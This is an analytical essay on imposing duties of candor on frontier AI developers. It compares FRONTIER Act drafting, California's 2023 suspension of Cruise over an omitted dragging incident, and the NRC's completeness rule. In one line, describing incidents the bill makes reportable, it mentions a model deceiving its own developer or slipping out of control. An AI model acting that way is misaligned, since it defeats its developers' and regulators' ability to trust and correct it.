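# Candor and full disclosure as conditions of an AI license

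## What is a duty of candor, and is there an AI license to attach it to?

A duty of candor is a legal duty to be truthful and complete toward a regulator, including about unwelcome facts that the regulator has not asked for. Nuclear plant operators, financial firms and robotaxi companies owe some version of it to the agencies that supervise them. In its strongest form, the duty is a license condition, which a permit holder must keep meeting or risk having the permit suspended or revoked. A company under such a condition can lose its right to operate for leaving a fact out of a report, even if reporting that fact would have had no consequences.

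Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, seem like natural candidates for the same duty of candor. But a license condition requires a license, and the United States mostly does not license these developers yet.

### Why honesty needs its own rule

A regulator of frontier AI sees very little directly. The developer trains the model, designs many of the safety tests, runs them on its own machines, keeps the raw logs of what the model did, and decides what goes into the report. An agency can hire outside testers, and probably should, but they test the model they receive for the dangers they have thought of, while an engineer who has already seen the model misbehave knows where to look.

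The regulator bases its decisions on facts supplied by the party with the most to lose from them. Ordinary safety rules don't fix this, because they penalize a failure only if somebody discovers it. If a failure would cost a company $10 million and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of discovering it, disclosing it costs $10 million and hiding it costs $1 million on average. A candor rule makes hiding it a separate offense. The regulator then has to prove only that the company hid the fact, not that the fact was itself a violation.

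### Four things the rule must settle

Suppose a developer truthfully tells its regulator that a new model failed to produce a working cyberattack in a two-hour test, but leaves out that the model succeeded when the test ran for twenty hours.

Whether the company has broken a rule depends first on how the rule treats omissions. A ban on false statements alone doesn't cover this case, since every word of the report is accurate. A ban that also covers misleading statements does, because the report is a half-truth, meaning it is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out. Neither ban applies if the company filed nothing about cyberattacks at all. To cover that case, the law needs a duty to volunteer, which requires a company to report significant information without being asked.

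Most such rules cover only material facts, because no regulator wants every line of every log. A fact is material if it could affect what a reasonable regulator decides or examines. The twenty-hour result might not have changed the final decision on the model, but it would surely have prompted more tests, so it is material. If the definition covered only facts that would have changed the decision, the company could argue that the regulator would have cleared the model anyway.

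State of mind is harder, at least for large organizations. The executive who signs the report may never have heard of the twenty-hour run. If the rule punishes only knowing falsehoods, the company can plead ignorance (unless the law combines what its various employees knew), and managers have a reason not to ask. A strict rule, which punishes errors regardless of what the company knew, removes that defense. It also punishes honest mistakes, which will be common in a field where people still argue about how to measure a dangerous capability.

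The last choice is the consequence of a breach, which can range from an order to correct the record, through fines and suspension, to the prosecution of individuals. This choice affects the others, because a strict standard is much easier to defend when a breach usually leads to a correction rather than a shutdown.

### How a license condition differs from a fine

To collect a fine, the government generally has to bring a case and prove the violation, and the company keeps operating in the meantime. A rich defendant can prolong this for years. Fraud claims are even harder, because the person suing normally has to show that the company knew its statement was false and that someone relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but prosecutors must prove that the liar acted knowingly and willfully, and a conviction doesn't by itself take a model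 offline.

With a license condition, the regulator can first suspend the permit on its own finding, and the company must then argue to get it back, as happened when California's motor vehicle department suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023. Delay then hurts the company rather than the public. If the regulator turns out to be wrong, the company will have gone through a suspension it didn't deserve.

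Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw or suspend a license. The exceptions are willful conduct and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The license holder's state of mind therefore also affects the procedure, since a holder who lies deliberately can lose the warning it would normally get for an honest mistake.

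If hospitals and government offices depend on a model, a regulator may also hesitate to suspend its license over a misleading paragraph, and the company will know that. Partial measures, such as barring certain uses or customers, are a more believable threat.

### What permission does a frontier developer need today?

No US law requires a developer to get government approval before it trains or releases a frontier model, so there is no statutory license to attach a duty of candor to. Three states have frontier AI laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that misleads a state can face penalties, but the state has no approval to withdraw.

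Federal practice is less clear. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary federal scheme in the days before June 4, 2026. Six months later, the administration had gone well beyond that scheme. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

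A large developer may therefore feel that it needs the White House's informal approval before a launch. That gives the White House leverage, but informal approval is a poor basis for a duty of candor because it may lack the written terms that come with a license. Those terms let the company know what it must disclose and let a court judge whether the agency had grounds to act.

### The federal proposals in December 2026

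In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licenses. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before sale, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. The bill also called for a plan that would recommend licensing requirements, but the latest action listed in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to a Senate committee that same month.

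None of the three leading proposals is currently law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations, in effect outside auditors, would evaluate the model. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

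The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so the process would act as a gate even if no one called it a license. The draft would also require incident reporting, impose civil penalties and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months.

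Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. Trahan has since released a revision that Obernolte has not formally backed. The original would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues rate the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

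Their comparison covers testing, liability and timing, but not what would happen to a developer that filed a false or incomplete report. A candor condition fits naturally in an approval regime, since an agency that approves a model based on the developer's test results has good reason to withdraw the approval if those results prove false. But someone still has to write the condition, and the July text of H.R. 9925 shows how uneven the drafting can be.

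### The honesty clauses in H.R. 9925

The bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large one also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, and for a very large one those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organization that holds a federal license. Different honesty rules then attach to different documents:

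| Document | Are omissions covered? | Must the error be material? | State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer's public transparency report on a new model | Yes, if they convey a false impression on a required subject | No threshold stated | Knowing, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Large developer's registration statement | Only "false information" is mentioned | No threshold stated | None stated | $10,000 a day |
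| Very large developer's report to the government after an assessment | Yes | Yes | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Licensed auditor's reports and opinions | Yes | Yes | Knowing | Loss of license |
| Plan the auditor submits to get its license | Yes, if they make the plan misleading | Yes | None stated | Loss of license |

As the last column shows, the bill requires the government to revoke an auditor's license if the auditor is found to have misled it, among other findings, but a developer that does the same pays money and keeps its model running.

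The rule for transparency reports covers half-truths, which many bans on misstatements do not. The report must include the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment that the developer conducted under its frontier AI framework, the published document that sets out how it assesses and limits such risks. If the twenty-hour test was part of such an assessment, the case against a developer that knowingly left it out would be strong. The case would be much weaker if a researcher ran the test informally, or if the people writing the report didn't know about it. The ban also applies only to transparency reports, not to the confidential incident reports or the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers would normally send every three months. Government lawyers could argue that a false incident report fails to satisfy the duty to report at all, which carries its own penalty, but the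 law doesn't say so explicitly.

The strictest rule on developers, which has no state-of-mind requirement and a penalty of up to $1 million a day, covers the report that follows an assessment. That report mostly relays the auditor's findings and the auditor's opinion of the company's planned fixes. The government will already have the findings, because the auditor must send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time. The strictest rule therefore applies where the regulator relies least on what the developer tells it, although officials could widen the report's contents by regulation.

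H.R. 9925 does contain a duty to volunteer information. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The bill covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises the danger. Deception that shows up in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count, and neither would the successful cyberattack in the twenty-hour test. If something a very large developer told the government after an assessment later becomes inaccurate or materially misleading, the auditor must report it within seven days of determining this. The bill places no matching duty on the developer, which would usually know sooner.

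Registration is the part of the bill that looks most like a license. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and includes nothing about safety. The section also gives officials no power to refuse or cancel a registration. A developer that left a false statement uncorrected for a year would owe $3.65 million, while any company in this tier has spent $1 billion or more on AI.

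The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model before a hearing, wholly or for particular users and purposes, but only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order requires a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close for that. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. Deceiving the regulator is not a ground for an order, so a developer caught hiding test results could keep its model on the market unless the Secretary also found an imminent catastrophic risk.

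## What did Cruise leave out, and what did it cost the company?

Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service. It needed state permits, and it lost them in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it acted because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging. The case is probably the nearest thing to a precedent for a candor condition on AI developers, because a company lost permission to operate an AI system partly over something it left out.

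### The crash and the night after it

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, ran her over and stopped, then drove about 20 feet at up to 7 mph with her trapped underneath. Cruise later explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error kept the software from detecting this.

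Most of what the public knows about the next day comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise hired the firm the day after the suspension to review how the company had dealt with regulators, and released the report the following January (Cruise, 2024).

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise staff had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives spent much of the night trying to correct them. Their background notes for reporters said the robotaxi had stopped immediately after the impact. The people who drafted the notes believed this, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the robotaxi had moved.

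At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and the director answered, "I believe so."

A 45-second video from the car's nine cameras showed the dragging and was ready by 2:14 a.m. Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data, so the link didn't reach the channel until 6:28 a.m. By then more than 100 people were on a crisis call that covered the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They considered correcting the press statement but decided not to. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop right after the impact.

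### The briefings on October 3

Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, at 10:30 that morning. In the preparatory meeting, according to an employee's notes, a deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said that Cruise would need to explain it. The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved. It planned to play the full video and wait for questions.

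The engineer played the video over a home internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that the engineer also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. The NHTSA officials didn't see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise described it. Somebody remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise's employees disagree about whether the engineer or a NHTSA official said this first, and it was probably a comment about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

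Cruise briefed the DMV an hour later. Its talking points for this meeting left out the dragging, even though two of the people preparing for it had discussed the dragging before the NHTSA call. DMV officials remember a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise participants remember the full video playing, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the engineer's computer couldn't settle which account was right. Cruise's chief legal officer sat with the DMV's director during the briefing and says he left still unaware of the dragging.

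Shortly after noon, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that no regulator had really "clued in" that the car had moved after running the woman over, and nobody called the regulators back to tell them.

At about 12:30 p.m. a Cruise employee called the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which separately licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. He, too, followed talking points that omitted the dragging. He says he offered to show the video. The CPUC analyst on the call swore that he didn't, although some internal Cruise messages support the employee's account.

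At the last briefing of the day, for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, the video played properly, and the officials asked to see it again. One asked whether the car was really moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the full video for the first time, and one later compared the moment the car started up again to a "jolt of lightning."

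Cruise's method could therefore inform a regulator if the connection held and an official watched closely and asked the right question. It relied entirely on officials to notice what Cruise had left unsaid, and the company could have removed the risk that they would miss it by saying it aloud in one sentence.

### The written reports

A bad connection can't explain what Cruise left out of its written reports. Under a standing NHTSA order, Cruise had to report the crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asked for the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details."

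A paralegal wrote the one-day report and, according to Quinn Emanuel, didn't know about the dragging at the time. Two senior employees had to approve the draft, including the deputy general counsel who had called the car's movement the biggest issue that morning. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and removed a line about the car being undamaged. No one discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m.

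Cruise had uploaded the full video to NHTSA about an hour before it filed the incomplete report, so the agency already had the missing fact. One of Cruise's lawyers later drafted a defense, arguing roughly that the report was meant to notify NHTSA of the crash and that Cruise had shown the agency the video anyway. That defense has some force against a charge of concealment, but it's a poor answer to a charge that the report was incomplete. If a company could meet a duty of completeness by handing over the evidence and leaving the bad part out of its own account, the regulator would have to check every report against its attachments.

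The ten-day report went wrong in a more ordinary way. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. One colleague replied that he had none, and says he meant only her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, and Cruise told NHTSA that nothing had changed. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 dates that filing to October 11 and records that Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3. GM had pressed for the correction, which came after California had suspended Cruise's permits.

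### How California turned an omission into a misrepresentation

The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. On October 10 it asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. On October 13 Cruise showed the DMV a longer video from only six cameras, without the low front views that captured the dragging most clearly. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the full video that day. At a tense meeting on October 16, a DMV representative said Cruise had misled the department. A California Highway Patrol official said Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things even when they didn't ask.

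California DMV's *Order of Suspension*, dated October 24, 2023, rests on two separate grounds in the state's rules for driverless vehicles on public roads. The DMV could suspend a permit if it determined from the vehicles' performance that they weren't safe for public operation, and it reached that conclusion because the car had moved with a person underneath. It could also suspend a permit if the manufacturer "has misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology.

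On this second ground, the DMV found in its order that Cruise "failed to disclose" the movement at the October 3 meeting. It added that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars effectively and on time. The DMV treated the omission as a misrepresentation, though it didn't identify a false statement by Cruise or find that anyone had meant to deceive the agency.

That was a fairly bold reading, because the misrepresentation clause, as it stood in October 2023, didn't mention omissions. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the grounds on which the department suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit the same day, and one of them, from the rule for testing permits, covers "any act or omission" that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public. A lawyer for Cruise could have argued that the people who wrote these rules knew how to include omissions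 and chose not to in the misrepresentation clause.

The DMV would have had a good reply, because by its account Cruise came to the meeting to explain the accident and showed footage that ended at the first stop. That makes the briefing a half-truth rather than pure silence. It would be harder to apply the same wording to a company that had never briefed the DMV.

The clause also applied whether or not the misrepresented information was material, and regardless of the company's state of mind. This made it easy to enforce against Cruise, which had left out a plainly important fact. Read literally, though, it would also let the department suspend a company over a trivial and innocent mistake.

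The suspension took effect at once and had no end date. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days of the request, but requesting one wouldn't have lifted the suspension in the meantime. The DMV let Cruise keep a third permit, for testing with a safety driver in the car.

Cruise had to answer eight demands to get its suspended permits back. Five concerned the car and its safety, and included a root-cause analysis and proof that any changes worked. The other three concerned candor. Cruise had to explain in detail why it hadn't initially shared complete and unedited data, describe how it would share such data in future, and hand over everything it had given NHTSA. The last item let the DMV compare what Cruise had told the two agencies about the same crash.

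### What the internal review found

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It interviewed no regulators, so its account of each meeting relies mainly on the memories of people who worked for Cruise and on messages and notes from the time. Cruise and GM were joint clients of the firm. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, observes that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

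Fortune (2024) also notes that the investigation couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that night. An employee's notes from an earlier internal inquiry quote one of these operators as saying, "You could see and hear the bumps." Quinn Emanuel learned of that operator and another only after Cruise had laid off a quarter of its workforce. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

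Cruise's defense was that it had meant the video to "speak for itself." Quinn Emanuel accepted that employees had intended this but didn't think it excused them. The firm called the approach fundamentally flawed and blamed it on poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. But it concluded that the evidence reviewed so far didn't establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA and played it for city officials on October 3, so trying to hide the same footage from the DMV would have made little sense.

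This is a good argument against a plan to hide the dragging permanently. It is weaker against a more modest kind of dishonesty, in which employees hope the regulator won't notice a bad fact and keep quiet when it doesn't. There is some evidence of that in two secondhand accounts. One interviewee reported hearing from a participant in the DMV meeting that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask," and another had heard that somebody said Cruise had "dodged a bullet." Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after a meeting doesn't prove an intent to deceive going into it. That is true of the meeting itself, but the deputy general counsel's message shows that at least one senior lawyer knew by early afternoon that the regulators had missed the point, and Cruise didn't correct them that day.

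### What Cruise later admitted

In November 2024, ten months after the report came out, Cruise admitted a federal criminal charge and accepted responsibility for it in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company meets agreed terms. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the offense as providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

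The admission and the review contradict each other less than they seem to. The charge rests on the written report, while Cruise's summary of the review limited the finding on intent to the spoken briefings of October 3. Prosecutors themselves attributed the missing part of the video to technical difficulties. But Quinn Emanuel concluded more broadly that the evidence didn't establish that employees had tried to mislead regulators about the accident. That is hard to reconcile with a false record made to influence an investigation.

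Cruise's admission is probably the better evidence about the written report, since Cruise made it against its own interest and the prosecutors had seen some privileged documents. It isn't conclusive, because companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial and no court tested this admission.

The prosecutors' announcement doesn't identify the person who had the intent. The paralegal who wrote the report said he hadn't heard about the dragging, but the lawyer who approved it had heard about it. A rule against knowing falsehoods is hard to apply when the writer and the approver knew different things. California's clause avoided this problem because it required only that the manufacturer had misrepresented something.

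### The fines

The CPUC imposed the smallest fine. In December 2023 it ordered Cruise to explain why the company shouldn't be sanctioned for giving the commission incomplete information and making misleading public comments about their dealings. Autoblog (2024) reported that the commission accused Cruise of misleading it "through omission." Cruise had disclosed the pullover and supplied the full video on October 19, the deadline for the CPUC's data request, but its written answer still didn't mention that the car had dragged anyone.

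Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500, the statutory $7,500 a day for the 15 days in which the commission lacked the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that amount. Claims Journal (2024) reported in June that the company would pay it, the maximum penalty the commission could impose, and supply more collision reports. According to SFist (2024), the commission turned down calls for an independent investigation.

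Cruise's largest fine was $1.5 million, from NHTSA in September 2024. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports, and the two sides settled. Cruise also had to write a plan for better crash reports and, every 90 days, describe its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. These duties last two years, with a possible third. A review of Cruise's older reports found four more, all about minor crashes, that lacked necessary details.

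The criminal fine was $500,000. Under the three-year agreement, Cruise also has to run a safety compliance program and report on it every year, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise fails to comply. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said it resolved the case this way partly because Cruise had cooperated, including by publishing the review, and because the employees it held responsible had left.

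The three fines add up to $2,112,500. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, had said the company was on a path to $1 billion in revenue by the end of 2024. At that rate, the fines would have been less than one day's revenue. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist, but that settled her own claim.

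### The lost business

Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The company paused driverless operations in every city and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It later stopped all its driving on public roads, even with people behind the wheel. Vogt resigned within weeks of the suspension. Cruise dismissed nine other executives and then cut 24% of its staff. GM reduced its spending on the company and took tighter control of it. In January 2024, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (Domonoske, 2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

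NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* shows that Cruise's permit to carry passengers was still suspended in June 2024, eight months after the crash. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported that by November Cruise had resumed testing in Arizona with safety drivers and planned to test in two Silicon Valley cities with people driving. In December, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

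### How much of this was the price of silence?

All three fines were for what Cruise told or failed to tell the authorities, not for how the car drove. Most of the executive departures can also be attributed to those disclosure failures, because Cruise linked the December departures to its "deficient response" to the incident.

It is much harder to tell how much of the suspension was due to the omission, because the fact that Cruise left out was also the safety failure. If the DMV had heard about the dragging on October 3, it might have suspended the permits that week on safety grounds alone. Cruise already had a troubled record. Welch describes an earlier collision with a Toyota Prius, a bug that left about a dozen cars blocking an intersection for hours, and disputes with San Francisco's fire department. On October 16, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around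 pedestrians that covered three incidents besides this one.

The timing suggests that candor mattered. The DMV had the full video on October 13 and left the permits in place for another eleven days. On October 23 a political consultant told Cruise he had heard from the governor's office that the DMV was "pissed" because it didn't believe it had seen the full video, and that it was considering revocation. But this is hearsay, and the department may simply have needed eleven days to study the footage and write an order.

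Later events weakly support the same conclusion. Cruise told NHTSA in early November that it had developed a software update that would have kept the car still. If the software had been the only problem, Cruise would probably have returned to service sooner. But the DMV had also asked for evidence that the changes worked, and Cruise had its own reasons to move slowly. Most likely, Cruise could have lost its permits for a while over the dragging even if it had disclosed it, and keeping quiet made them harder to win back. GM's later decision to stop funding the robotaxis is less closely connected to the silence, since the reasons GM gave would apply to an honest company too.

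Cruise's silence also delayed a safety decision. At 12:40 p.m. on October 3, the company's safety and engineering staff asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify it. The DMV could have overruled them that afternoon, but its officials had just left a briefing where nobody told them about the dragging.

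## How does the nuclear regulator require complete and accurate information?

California had to stretch a clause about misrepresentation to suspend Cruise for an omission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials in the United States, has a rule written to cover omissions. Section 50.9 of its regulations requires reactor companies to give the agency complete and accurate information, and adds a separate duty to volunteer information. A company that breaks the rule can lose its license. The NRC adopted it in 1987, after about a decade of enforcing a harsher and vaguer rule.

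### The two duties in section 50.9

Paragraph (a) of the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires anything a license holder or applicant provides to the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects." The same standard applies to every record that a statute, regulation, order or license condition requires the company to keep, even if nobody at the NRC reads it. Paragraph (a) has no state-of-mind requirement, so a company that files a materially incomplete report violates it even if everyone involved believed the report was complete.

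Under paragraph (b), a company must notify the NRC, without being asked, of information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. It must do so within two working days of identifying the information. The duty covers only information that the company doesn't already have to report under another rule.

The section is therefore strict about what a company says and lenient about what it fails to notice.

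The NRC applies the same pair of duties beyond power plants. eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) uses identical wording for companies and hospitals that hold licenses for nuclear materials. A newer version, eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* for reactor designs and combined licenses, also covers a company whose standard design the NRC has approved, even if the company never runs a reactor. The NRC's separate rule for individually licensed control-room operators contains only the accuracy duty. The Commission proposed requiring them to volunteer information too, but dropped that requirement from the final version.

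The NRC has more difficulty requiring accurate information from suppliers that have neither a license nor an approved design. A 2013 petition asked the agency to extend the accuracy duty to them. Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 12 No. 40* reports that the NRC accepted the idea for rulemaking in 2015, gave it low priority and eventually abandoned it. The agency had found only one case of safety-significant bad information that a 1999 rule hadn't addressed, which was in a technical report.

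### How silence became a false statement

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a license for "any material false statement" in an application, or in a statement of fact that the agency has formally demanded. The Act doesn't specify whether omissions or honest mistakes count. The NRC settled both questions in a dispute with the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO), which wanted to build four reactors at North Anna, in Louisa County, Virginia.

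The dispute was about a geological fault under the site. In 1975 a licensing board within the NRC found that VEPCO had made 12 material false statements between 1968 and 1973. It fined the company $60,000, which Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) calls part of the most severe penalties in the board's 13-year history. The Commission reviewed the case in 1976 and reduced the number of false statements to seven and the fine to $32,500.

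Some of the charges concerned VEPCO's written statements about the geology. Others concerned its failure to present evidence of suspected faulting at its construction permit hearings and to give the agency reports by its own geology consultant. The Commission held that a material omission counts as a material false statement, and that a company can make such a statement without knowing it is false.

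VEPCO appealed, and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the order in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). The case was a clear test of strict liability, because both sides agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements when it made them, and nobody accused it of intending to deceive. The court accepted the Commission's reading because the agency needs full information to protect the public. It treated VEPCO's good faith as a reason for a small fine, not as a defense. It also rejected a local environmental group's argument that the fine was too mild.

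The case also shows that information can be material even if it doesn't reveal a danger. In a related proceeding, the NRC's appeal board had already decided that the site was stable and that VEPCO could build there safely despite the fault. That didn't help VEPCO, because the Commission asked only whether a reasonable member of its staff should consider the information in doing their job.

The Commission left room for expert judgment. It cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's opinion because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated with reasonable care. The Fourth Circuit added that an opinion the applicant didn't genuinely hold might be treated differently.

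In 1977 a Justice Department memorandum recommended against prosecuting VEPCO for failing to disclose the fault. The same omission could therefore support a civil penalty but be a weak basis for prosecution.

### Why the NRC changed course in 1987

The VEPCO decision gave the NRC broad power, but it applied the term "material false statement" both to an engineer who forgot to mention a draft report and to a manager who lied to an inspector. Most people equate that phrase with lying. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987) records the Commission's unanimous approval of a replacement and attaches marked-up pages of the rule with its reasoning.

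The Commission thought the label might lead people to withhold information for fear that the agency would brand them as liars. A few commenters argued that a frightening label would instead give companies more reason to report fully and on time. The Commission reserved the label for egregious cases, such as a sworn statement that the speaker knows is false, and chose to punish everything else as an ordinary violation of the new rule.

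This did not reduce the agency's legal power, because the Act also lets it revoke a license for violating any of its regulations. Once a regulation required completeness, the NRC could fine a company or revoke its license without showing that it had made a "false statement." One commenter objected that the Act allows revocation only for falsehoods in an application or a formally demanded statement. The Commission replied that the new rule rested on its wider licensing powers, and that it would never have licensed a company that wasn't committed to telling it the truth.

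A legislature writing a candor condition for AI could copy this design. If the license statute allows suspension for breach of any regulation, the regulator can define candor in a rule and refine it later without asking courts to decide how broadly to read the word "false."

### What "identified" leaves out

The VEPCO decision had required companies to volunteer any information material to a licensing decision. The 1987 rule narrowed this duty. Under paragraph (b), a company breaks the duty "only if" it fails to report information that it has itself identified as significant.

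The duty in paragraph (b) applies only once a company actually recognizes a problem, which may affect how hard it looks for one. A company doesn't violate the paragraph by overlooking a warning sign in its own data, or by examining the sign and wrongly deciding that it is harmless, even if a competent engineer would have seen the problem at once.

The Commission had two main reasons for the limit. Many commenters opposed paragraph (b) altogether, and several predicted that cautious companies would flood the agency with paperwork because nobody had defined "significant." The Commission thought a company could more easily report what it had recognized as important than predict what the NRC would later call material. It also had less need for a sweeping duty than in 1976, because it had since written specific reporting rules for defects, plant events and other safety information, which apply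 independently of paragraph (b).

A company could deny having recognized anything, so the Commission expected to rely on objective signs of recognition rather than on the company's word. The Cruise lawyer's remark that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly" would have been such a sign. Under a rule like paragraph (b), Cruise would have had two working days from that remark to tell California, which got the full video ten days later.

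VEPCO would probably still lose under the current rule. Its inaccurate written statements would violate paragraph (a) whatever it believed. It is less clear whether withholding the consultant's reports would be a violation. If VEPCO hadn't seen their importance, paragraph (b) wouldn't have required it to send them. But the NRC could argue that an application describing the site's geology is incomplete without them and so violates paragraph (a). The "identified" limit protects a company most when it has told the regulator nothing on a subject.

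Paragraph (a) alone would cover the developer that left its successful twenty-hour cyberattack test out of a report. If the developer had filed no report on cyberattacks, the regulator would have to show that someone at the company had understood what the result meant.

### How the NRC grades violations

Because the rule is strict, the NRC needs a way to distinguish a typing error from a cover-up. It assigns most violations a severity level, from IV for minor ones to I for the most serious. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the agency mainly uses notices of violation and fines. It can also modify, suspend or revoke a license, or bar individuals from the industry temporarily or permanently.

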